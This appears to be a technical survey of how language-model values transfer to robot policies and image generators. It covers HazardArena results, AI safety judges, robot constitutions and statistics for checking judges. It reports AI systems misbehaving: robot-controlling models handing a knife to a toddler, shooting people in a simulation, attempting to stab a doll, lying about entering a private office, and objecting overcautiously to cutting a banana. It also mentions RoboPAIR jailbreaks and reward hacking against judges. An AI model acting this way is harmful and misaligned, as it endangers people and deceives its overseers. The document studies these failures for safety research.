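A video contains more information, but the judge's score may still not reflect most of it. RoboReward's scale rates only the final state, and only against what the instruction asked for. A robot that knocks over a vase while putting a cup on the shelf should therefore get 5 out of 5 on this scale.

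Luo and colleagues' fix for wrong-drawer failures makes this problem worse. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress, and wrong-drawer failures stayed near their original level. But the same step would also put a broken vase back in its place before Robometer scored the attempt. The team also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but this failed because successful attempts nudged the other drawers too.

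Developers could instead score each attempt twice. One judge would use the restored images to decide whether the robot had done the task, and a second could look at the original images and answer an open-ended question about harm, as GPT-4o-mini did for the cat. Developers would need to multiply the two scores, because if they added them, placing the cup well could still make up for damaging the vase.

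## Robot policies built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) contains a language model, so nobody has to pass values to it through labels or rewards. But a VLA responds with movements, and its training may never have connected those movements to anything the language model would refuse to do.

### From sentences to movements

Developers usually train a vision-language-action model (VLA) in two stages, according to Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety. They start with a vision-language model already trained on web text, captioned images and videos. They then fine-tune it on recordings of robots at work, which pair each camera image with the robot's next movement. One important collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million of these demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Developers often freeze the visual encoder during fine-tuning, or change it only slightly,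 so that it keeps what it learned from the web.

The model also needs a way to output movements. RT-2, an early VLA, treated them as words. This approach divides the range of each movement into bins and gives each bin its own token, the unit in which a language model writes. If $a$ is the movement along one axis, with limits $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, and there are $K$ bins, the number of the token is

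$$k = \left\lfloor K\,\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\right\rfloor$$

If a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, and that range is divided into 256 bins, a move of 1 centimetre to the right becomes token 153. The model outputs one token for each axis, and software turns the tokens back into a movement.

Writing tokens one at a time can be too slow for delicate work, so other VLAs have a separate action module. In $\pi_0$, this module uses *flow matching*. During training, a demonstrated movement $a$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1, and the module $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

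$$a^{s} = s\,a + (1-s)\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(a^{s},s,h) - (a-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

$h$ stands for the language model's internal vectors for the camera images and the instruction. To produce a movement, the module starts with pure noise and adjusts it in the predicted direction over a few small steps.

### Where a refusal could be lost

Suppose that the original vision-language model would refuse to help hand a knife to a baby. If the VLA uses action tokens, it could still refuse at the start of fine-tuning, because the same output layer can write either words or movements. Let $w$ be the probability that the output begins with an ordinary word. The demonstrated movement can have at most the remaining probability, so the loss on each demonstration satisfies

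$$-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,l)\ \ge\ -\log(1-w)$$

Let $w$ be the probability that the model begins its output with a word. If $w$ is 0.9, the loss is at least 2.3, and it can approach zero only if $w$ does. Training therefore teaches the model to always begin with a movement instead of a word. This removes verbal refusals along with all other sentences, even if the demonstrations contain nothing dangerous.

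A separate action module can't produce sentences, so it can refuse only through the robot's actions, such as holding still or backing away. The language model's vectors might still encode that a request is dangerous, and the module could learn to respond to that information. But it would need demonstrations in which danger changed what the robot did, and the usual recordings contain almost none.

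Some developers, including RT-2's, mix web data into the robot training, which probably helps preserve the model's text answers but may not keep its movements safe. For example, after Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pointing tasks and text refusals, it became less likely to refuse when answering with coordinates. Narrow training can therefore make a model less safe in the task's output format, even while its conversation becomes safer.

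### The same movement, safe and unsafe

*HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robot policies can tell a dangerous task from a harmless one. It uses matched pairs of simulated tasks that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The two versions, called *twins*, share the room, the starting positions and the skill, and differ only in the roles of the objects and the wording of the instruction.

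The full collection has 51 scenarios in seven hazard categories: electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal, privacy and property. The main experiment used ten pairs that cover all seven. The researchers trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of ten safe tasks, and this training included no unsafe instructions.

A robot can fail at a dangerous task through clumsiness, so the researchers recorded how far each attempt went:

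- *Attempt* means that the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
- *Commit* means that the gripper or the object reached a critical position, such as the area above a power socket, from which the harm was close to happening.
- *Success* means that the task was complete, which in an unsafe twin means that the harm occurred.

A stage counts only if the run has already reached the one before it. Commit doesn't require a firm grip, so a robot that completes the dangerous motion but drops the object on the way still reaches that stage. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each stage, averaged over the ten pairs, with the safe twin listed first.

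| Policy | Attempt (safe / unsafe) | Commit (safe / unsafe) | Success (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54 / 43 | 14 / 13 | 7 / 6 |
| VLA-Adapter | 73 / 70 | 53 / 44 | 25 / 22 |
| NORA | 82 / 69 | 68 / 50 | 28 / 23 |
| $\pi_0$ | 86 / 80 | 66 / 61 | 36 / 33 |

The better a policy was at safe tasks, the more often it completed the dangerous ones. Policies also completed dangerous tasks more often as training progressed. In one such task, the robot had to put something harmful, such as medication or a battery, into a drinking glass. Early in training, the four policies did this in 0% to 2% of runs. By the end, they did it in 5%, 18%, 27% and 34% of runs, in the order of the table.

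$\pi_0$ attempted to hand the object to a baby in every run, whether the object was safe or dangerous. It succeeded in 71% of the safe runs and 67% of the dangerous ones, and it reached the commit stage in 92% of the safe runs and 94% of the dangerous ones.

A lower success rate on a harmful task also doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is safer. When the task was to insert a metal utensil into a power outlet, NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of runs and VLA-Adapter in only 46%. NORA succeeded slightly less often (34% against 36%) because it was worse at the last step.

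All four policies did somewhat worse on the unsafe twins overall, and NORA also attempted them less often. This could reflect slight caution, but the policies also had not been trained on those instructions. The largest drop was for microwaving an egg, where $\pi_0$'s commit rate fell from 35% to 11%. Since $\pi_0$ also gives dangerous objects to babies, the drop probably comes from difficulty handling the egg or following the unfamiliar instruction, rather than from caution.

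Chen and colleagues call the rise in dangerous behaviour *hazard amplification*. The policies could hardly complete any task early in training, so we would expect both columns to rise if the policies gained skill and ignored danger. The results show that training on safe tasks didn't produce caution, but not that it erased caution the policies already had, because we can't tell whether a robot that can't yet insert a fork would have declined to.

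The researchers suspect that the underlying language models contained knowledge of the dangers, which the training on movements suppressed or failed to use. They point out that Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model they used as a judge, recognised many of the same hazards. But none of the four policies is built on that model. Asking each policy's own language model about the same instructions, before and after fine-tuning, would be a more direct test.

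### Demonstrations of declining

Recording people as they steer a robot towards a dangerous act and then stop would be slow and risky, so the researchers generated the recordings automatically. In each one, the simulated arm begins the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its resting position before the commit stage. The researchers paired these recordings with unsafe instructions and retrained two of the policies on equal numbers of these and the safe demonstrations.

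| Policy | Training | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| $\pi_0$ | Safe tasks only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| $\pi_0$ | With refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Dangerous behaviour nearly disappeared, and neither policy became worse at the safe tasks. The fall in the commit rate matters most, because it means the arm stopped early rather than failing at the end of the task. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a VLA from refusing a dangerous task.

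Chen and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the policies learned to match surface patterns. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose two versions look and sound almost alike, such as those about handing something to a baby. Failures involving hazards that are easy to recognise from a single word or object, such as a power outlet or a stove, had largely disappeared. A policy that understood the danger should have less trouble with the similar pairs than one that had learned to turn back whenever the instruction mentions a stove. The average could also hide a serious remaining failure, since a rate of 0.04 over ten tasks could mean 4% on each, or 40% on one and zero on the rest.

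The refusals in training seem to have covered the same kinds of task as the test, so memorisation is hard to rule out. The evidence for a general concern for safety would have been much better if training had left out every electrical hazard and the policy had still refused to put a fork in a socket.

The improvement was even larger in tests on a real robot arm. The researchers ran $\pi_0$ on five groups of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used an unlit cigarette, an unplugged power strip and a soft mannequin in place of the baby.

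| Task | Safe success (trained without / with refusals) | Unsafe success (trained without / with refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the baby an object | 89% / 83% | 82% / 0% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% / 35% | 41% / 0% |
| Throwing away a cigarette | 37% / 55% | 33% / 0% |
| Putting something into an outlet | 33% / 33% | 25% / 1% |
| Combining cleaning products | 29% / 31% | 17% / 1% |

The policy completely solved the baby task here, although it was one of the hardest for the retrained policies in simulation. This may be because each group had only one unsafe instruction, so the policy needed to recognise just five sentences. The figures also cover only completed harms. The researchers labelled cases in which the arm started a dangerous movement and stalled, but the published comparison leaves them out.

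The benchmark's designers decided which instructions were unsafe, and a motion planner produced the refusals, so the policies didn't learn from a language model's values. The experiment shows that a VLA can learn a prohibition from demonstrations, but it leaves open whether the prohibition could come from the VLA's own language model.

### A judge that can stop the robot

The other remedy that Chen and colleagues tested does use a language model's judgment. The VLA is unchanged, and a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, decides whether the robot's movements may go ahead. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, such as "insert" or "pour", and returns a risk score and a decision. If it refuses, the robot holds still.

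The table shows what share of the unsafe scenarios the judge stopped and what share of the safe ones it stopped by mistake.

| Category | Unsafe scenarios stopped | Safe scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The judge missed every property hazard. When the robot was about to throw valuables into the bin, the judge rated the risk 0.1 and allowed the action as harmless. It may not have classified the loss of a ring as harm, because it was instructed only to assess whether the next step "could cause harm". A written rule about other people's belongings might fix this, but the researchers didn't try one.

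With text alone, the judge stopped 92% of the unsafe scenarios and 25% of the safe ones. With text and an image, it stopped 83% and 14%. With the image alone, it stopped only 24% of the unsafe scenarios. So it recognised danger mostly from the wording, and the image mainly helped it avoid false alarms. A harmless instruction in a dangerous scene, such as "put the pan down" when a child's hand is on the counter, would probably be harder for it than these tests suggest.

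Another limitation is that the judge takes about 3 seconds to answer, so the system runs it once at the start and then about every 20 steps, and relies on the latest answer in between. If a toddler walks up to the robot just after a check, the old permission still applies until the next check.

The policy itself learns nothing from the judge, so without the judge the robot will hand over the knife as readily as before. Developers could combine the two remedies by using the judge to select which instructions to pair with demonstrations of refusal. The policy would then learn the judge's values but also miss the harms the judge misses, so it would probably refuse to put a phone on the stove but still throw away a wallet.

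### Questions about safety

Much of the research on robot safety has tested language models' answers to written questions, without moving a robot. An early audit, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024), gave language models written tasks of the kind a robot might have. The models labelled people from some groups as untrustworthy and accepted harmful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Current models do much better on questions of this kind.

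*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduced a much larger set of questions called ASIMOV. One part starts from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator adds it, and the language model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene. Another part is based on injury reports from American hospitals, and a third consists of moral dilemmas. The tested model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and the researchers compare its answers with people's.

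Gemini 1.5 Pro used the photographs to write rules for robots, each meant to prevent the harm in a dangerous scene. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. An automatic procedure merged many such rules into a *constitution*, a list that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model then judges whether an instruction violates it.

Rules written for one situation often fail in another. A robot that must never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery involves cutting the patient. To find such cases, a language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this several times. In the surgery example, the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

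The researchers ran two tests of each constitution: an ordinary test with the plain prompt, and a reversed test in which the prompt also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution strictly. All figures are Gemini 1.5 Pro's percentage agreement with people.

| Constitution | Ordinary | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
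| Asimov's Three Laws, amended 10 times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |

Amending the 32 generated rules raised the average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but more than half of this gain came from the reversed test. In the ordinary test, agreement rose from 79.1% to 86.7%, compared with 83.6% when the model had no constitution. The original 32 rules therefore seem to have made its judgments worse, although the comparison isn't exact because a model without a constitution answers a slightly different question. Amending Asimov's laws, by contrast, lowered their average by more than 7 points.

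The reversed test separates the values in the rules from those in the model. A short constitution about what a good person would do gave excellent results in the ordinary test, but it relies on the model's own idea of a good person and did much worse when the prompt reversed that idea. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" works with or without the reversal. Developers who want to carry values from a strong model to a weaker one would therefore do better with specific rules. However, the most successful constitution has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and a robot would have to process it with every request.

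Its lead over the others may also be partly due to chance. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, and with about 1,140 human labels, chance can move a score by a point or two. The highest of several hundred such scores is usually somewhat inflated.

Models can also apply constitutions too literally. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard cutting the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, and they recommend that people review and edit any generated constitution before using it.

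The researchers also tested whether a second model could catch commands from a robot's main model once an attacker had control of that model. The commands came from RoboPAIR, a 2024 project that tricked the language models controlling several robots into accepting harmful requests. Each of the seven cases involved a self-driving vehicle, such as one heading for a pedestrian. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged five of the seven correctly without any rules. It got all seven right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Guessing would have got about four right, so a test of seven cases is weak evidence.

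All of these results concern text answers. A constitution can guide a model that reads it and replies, but a VLA that has only learned to turn short instructions into movements has not been trained to follow a long list of rules. In practice, the constitution would have to guide a separate model that checks each instruction before the VLA receives it, in the same position as HazardArena's judge.

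### What the Gemini Robotics reports measure

Google DeepMind's current robots have such a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes as a high-level brain for robots. It watches the video feed, talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and a VLA of the developer's choice carries out the movements. The planning model still answers in text, so it can keep its refusal behavior and decline to give the VLA a dangerous step. The VLA may also be a modified language model. For example, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one based on the company's small Gemma models.

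The planning model's safety results come mostly from tests of reasoning. Hansen and Xu report large gains on two benchmarks, one for following instructions about physical constraints and one for noticing people nearby. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model complies with Gemini's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. Those policies cover generated content, so this result provides little information about a robot's movements.

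In one result that does concern behaviour, the planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and describes several other layers of physical and operational protection. Stopping for a nearby person is also a fairly simple rule. It would prevent many collisions, but it wouldn't stop a robot from leaving a pan on a hot stove in an empty kitchen.

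The newest version is Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA introduced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that measures how well robot systems resist attempts to trick them into unsafe behaviour. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. Because Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose model and not the new VLA, the score doesn't measure how the VLA behaves when someone simply asks it to do something dangerous.

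Testing a VLA's own behaviour in dangerous situations is difficult because researchers would have to create those situations. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) instead uses a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, so researchers can check whether a policy would break a safety rule without putting anyone at risk. They validated the simulator against more than 1,600 runs on a real two-armed robot, with eight versions of the policy and five tasks. This approach tests what the robot does, but its results are only as reliable as the video model's predictions.

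### General models in control of a robot

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can't be the only reason a language model's caution doesn't transfer to a robot, because the same gap appears in models without any robot training. General-purpose models can now control robots directly by looking at camera images and calling software functions that move the robot. Demonstrations haven't overwritten these models' refusals, and the models can stop at any time and explain why.

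*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in written questions and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in their written answers. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected what it had done.

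The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict how often these failures would happen in a home. They attribute much of the harm to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A model may value children's safety as much as it does in conversation and still deliver the knife because it didn't notice the toddler. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the denials about the office, where the model often had the relevant information but gave a false account.

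A model is even less likely to have misunderstood an instruction that itself describes the harm. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots and received five dangerous requests. These included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. Nobody had to trick the models into trying, according to *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026).

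*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly, each model tried each task 20 times, which means that one model refused one task every time and the three models together refused only two of the other 280 trials. This looks more like a firm rule against one kind of danger than a weak general reluctance. A model may also have treated stabbing a doll as harmless, but that explanation doesn't work for mixing chemicals that are dangerous in themselves.

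Models differ greatly in whether they harm people without being told to. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had five models control a simulated robot that carried a gun and whose only task was to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then continued with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

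The results for the last three models suggest that a strong prohibition can carry over from conversation to robot control, at least when the harm is as obvious as shooting a person. Shooting also has its own command in this simulation, so a model has to choose it by name. A VLA outputs movements without such labels. Handing a knife to a baby takes almost the same movement as handing over a toy, so the policy has to understand the scene to distinguish the two.

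## How to check what was transferred

If a generator or robot behaves badly, the transfer of values from its teacher model may have failed at any point from the teacher's first judgment to the last training step. To find where, engineers can run the same test cases through every stage and compare each stage's results with those of the stage before.

### Following one value through the chain

Take an image generator trained on a vision-language model's verdicts about harm, with a reward model in between.

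| Comparison | What low agreement suggests |
|---|---|
| People and the teacher, on written cases | The teacher didn't hold the value to begin with |
| The teacher on written cases and on pictures of them | The teacher misses harm in pictures |
| The teacher and the reward model, on pictures | The labels, or the way developers combined them, lost the value |
| The reward model and the trained generator | Training didn't follow the reward |

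The last comparison takes extra work because a generator produces images rather than judgments. Engineers can choose prompts that allow both a harmful and a restrained image, have the reward model score one of each, and check whether the generator produces the kind that scored higher.

Suppose the four agreement rates $a_i$ are 95%, 90%, 92% and 80%. If errors at each stage are independent of the others and equally likely in both directions, the agreement $A$ between people and the generator follows from

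$$2A-1 = \prod_i (2a_i-1) = 0.9\times0.8\times0.84\times0.6 \approx 0.36$$

so $A$ is only 68%, although no single link looks terrible. If the errors never fell on the same case, it would be 57%. Engineers should therefore compare people with the generator directly as well.

Chen and colleagues came closest to such a check by testing the judges first and then the generators trained on their verdicts. GPT-4o judged safety better than Gemini Ultra, but that lead didn't carry over to its generator, perhaps because GPT-4o declared so many ties.

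A teacher model can also limit the quality of the reward model trained on its outputs. *RationalRewards* (2026), which presents an image reward model, treats that model's quality as capped by the Qwen model that wrote its training explanations. The cap isn't strict, because averaging can remove a teacher's random errors.

### Controls that show cause

Comparing the student before and after training shows that something changed, but the cause may not be the teacher's criterion. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems that the model couldn't have seen before.

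The result also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one language model on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. An image generator might likewise become milder after almost any further training.

A better control is a student trained the same way but without the criterion, as when Wu and colleagues left out GPT-4 Vision's harmlessness ratings. Leaving out a criterion also changes how much reward the student receives. A *yoked* control avoids this by giving the student's twin the same rewards as the student, whatever the twin does. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), models whose rewards depended on their answers gave one particular answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, and their twins gave it in 634. The twins had therefore practised different answers from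 the other models, and yoking can't remove that difference.

The third control reverses the criterion, so that the harmful picture wins. Let $h_0$ be the share of harmful pictures from a student trained without the criterion, $h_+$ the share with it and $h_-$ the share with it reversed. Then

$$\text{effect of the verdicts} = \frac{h_- - h_+}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the subject} = \frac{h_+ + h_-}{2} - h_0$$

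If the shares are 20%, 4% and 36%, the verdicts account for 16 points and the subject for none. If the reversed student instead draws harmful pictures only 6% of the time, the verdicts account for 1 point and the subject lowers the share by 15. This would mean the student had learned to avoid the subject regardless of the labels.

The experiment with cat-hating teachers was a control of this kind, and it showed that the subject of cats carried over to the pictures but the hatred did not. For owls and the colour crimson, Amjith and colleagues added a teacher that was focused on the trait but neutral towards it. All three teachers shifted their students' representations of unrelated pictures by similar amounts.

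Varying the amount of training data gives further evidence that the data causes the shift. The average shift for animals and colours rose from 0.81% with 10,000 number sequences to 5.44% with 100,000. Engineers should also measure related traits, because Zhao and Zhong found that students often pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

Reversing a harmlessness criterion trains a model to prefer harm, so it may be wiser to reverse a harmless preference, such as one for blue cars, that is transferred to the student in the same way.

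### Agreement beyond chance

Most everyday cases are harmless, which makes agreement look better than it is. If two models each call 95% of cases safe, and do so independently, the share on which they agree by chance is

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

Agreement on 90% of cases is not evidence that two models share a standard. If each model flags 50 of 1,000 cases and they never flag the same one, they still agree on the 900 cases that neither flags.

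Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In this example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of −0.05. Agreement of 97% gives a kappa of 0.68 and means that the models flagged 35 cases in common.

The correction makes a large difference. For *VibeVideoBench* (2026), three panels of AI judges checked videos that AI agents had made by writing code. Any two panels agreed on 91% to 95% of the pass-or-fail checks, but kappa was only 0.42 to 0.54, because most checks passed. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 66.5% of images and 74.4% of videos. After a similar correction, the figures were 0.28 and 0.31.

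Comparing totals is an even weaker check, because two judges could flag entirely different items and still reach the same total. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes an image model that judges its own pictures to build safety training data. To validate the model's judgment, the paper compares how many of 500 pictures the model called harmful with how many people did.

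Kappa tends to be low when harmful cases are rare, even for a fairly accurate judge. Kappa is easier to interpret when the test set has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, especially if engineers report agreement separately for each.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a generator's pictures as harmful. The true share depends on the judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$, the share of harmful pictures that it flags, and its *specificity* $q_0$, the share of harmless pictures that it passes. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful pictures, the flagged share is

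$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, $\theta$ is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. Of 1,000 pictures, about 67 are harmful. The judge flags 53 of them along with 47 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

The error rates themselves come from pictures that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the approximate variance of the corrected estimate for $n$ test cases, $m_1$ labelled harmful cases and $m_0$ labelled harmless ones:

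$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 test pictures and 100 labelled pictures each for harmful and harmless content, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, almost as large as the estimate. Most of this comes from uncertainty about how often harmless pictures are wrongly flagged. Labelling 1,000 harmless pictures instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 3 points, while labelling more harmful pictures would hardly reduce it.

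The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety judges on 500 generated images that were harmful because of what they enable, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures, and on 200 harmless images of similar kinds. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its flags contained almost no information about this sort of harm.

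GPT-5.4 flagged 62.6% of the harmful images and none of the harmless ones when given a general safety policy. It flagged 90.8% of the harmful images when it checked separate conditions for each kind of harm. A judge's error rates depend on the type of harm and the instructions, so engineers can't assume that rates measured in another test will apply to theirs.

The judge's error rates on the untrained student's outputs may not apply to the trained student. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates across models assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on each. Reward hacking breaks that assumption because it pushes the student towards the pictures that the judge gets wrong. People should label a fresh sample of the student's outputs after training.

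### Matched pairs and clean records

Matched pairs, such as HazardArena's twin scenarios, need a calculation that keeps the pairs together. Suppose a robot completes 70 of 100 harmless tasks and 60 of their dangerous twins. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which it completed only the harmless task, and $c$ the number in which it completed only the dangerous one. The difference and its standard error are

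$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 0, the difference is 10 points with a margin of about 6, which is good evidence that the robot treats the twins differently. If $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 20, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin is about 14, so it could easily be chance. To show that training with the criterion caused the difference, engineers also need to measure the difference in a control robot trained without it. If the difference were 45 points in the first robot and 10 in the control, they could attribute 35 points to the criterion.

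A clean record proves less than it seems to. If a robot does no harm in $n$ independent trials, the highest harm rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model never fails in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14% for 20 trials, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. HazardArena's retrained robot arm never gave the mannequin a dangerous object in 100 trials, so it might still do so up to about 3 times in 100. The bound covers only situations like the ones in the test.

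If an AI judge is looking for the failures, its sensitivity also matters. On Zhu's images, the safety detector LlavaGuard caught only 1.6% of the harmful ones. At that rate, it would flag none of 100 harmful images about 20% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a flagged rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some cases.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

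A check is circular if the judge shares the teacher's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in text in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and used the three teachers to judge the students.

Let $w_{AB}$ be the win rate of teacher A's student when model B is the judge, and $\bar w_A$ the average of $w_{AA}$ and $w_{AB}$. Their score for *preference leakage* is

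$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score averaged 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers and 2.8% with judges from an older series. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage. Students trained with DPO on the teachers' preferences, which is closer to how developers train image generators, scored only 5.2%. But leakage was greater for subjective criteria such as fairness than for more objective ones such as completeness, so tests of values may be especially prone to it.

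The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. Style seems to cause part of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, one pair's score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Evidence from beyond plain text is less direct. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions. After they adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, every model still favoured its own. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini both favoured their own illustrated explanations. However, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong self-preference in judgments about child safety.

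Engineers can measure favouritism by comparing a related judge with both people and unrelated judges, as *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does. Suppose people prefer the student's output in 50% of comparisons, unrelated judges in 55% and the related judge in 62%. The related judge exceeds people by 12 points, but unrelated judges also exceed them by 5, so 7 points are attributable to the relationship. A judge may prefer a related model's output simply because it is better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) likewise keeps the candidate fixed and compares judges.

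*CoEval* (2026) excludes every judge made by the student's developer. A transfer test should also exclude judges made by the teacher's developer. This removes most of the favouritism, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of written answers. On general questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60. If $\rho$ is the average correlation, $k$ judges are worth roughly

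$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so these three were worth about 1.4 on safety.

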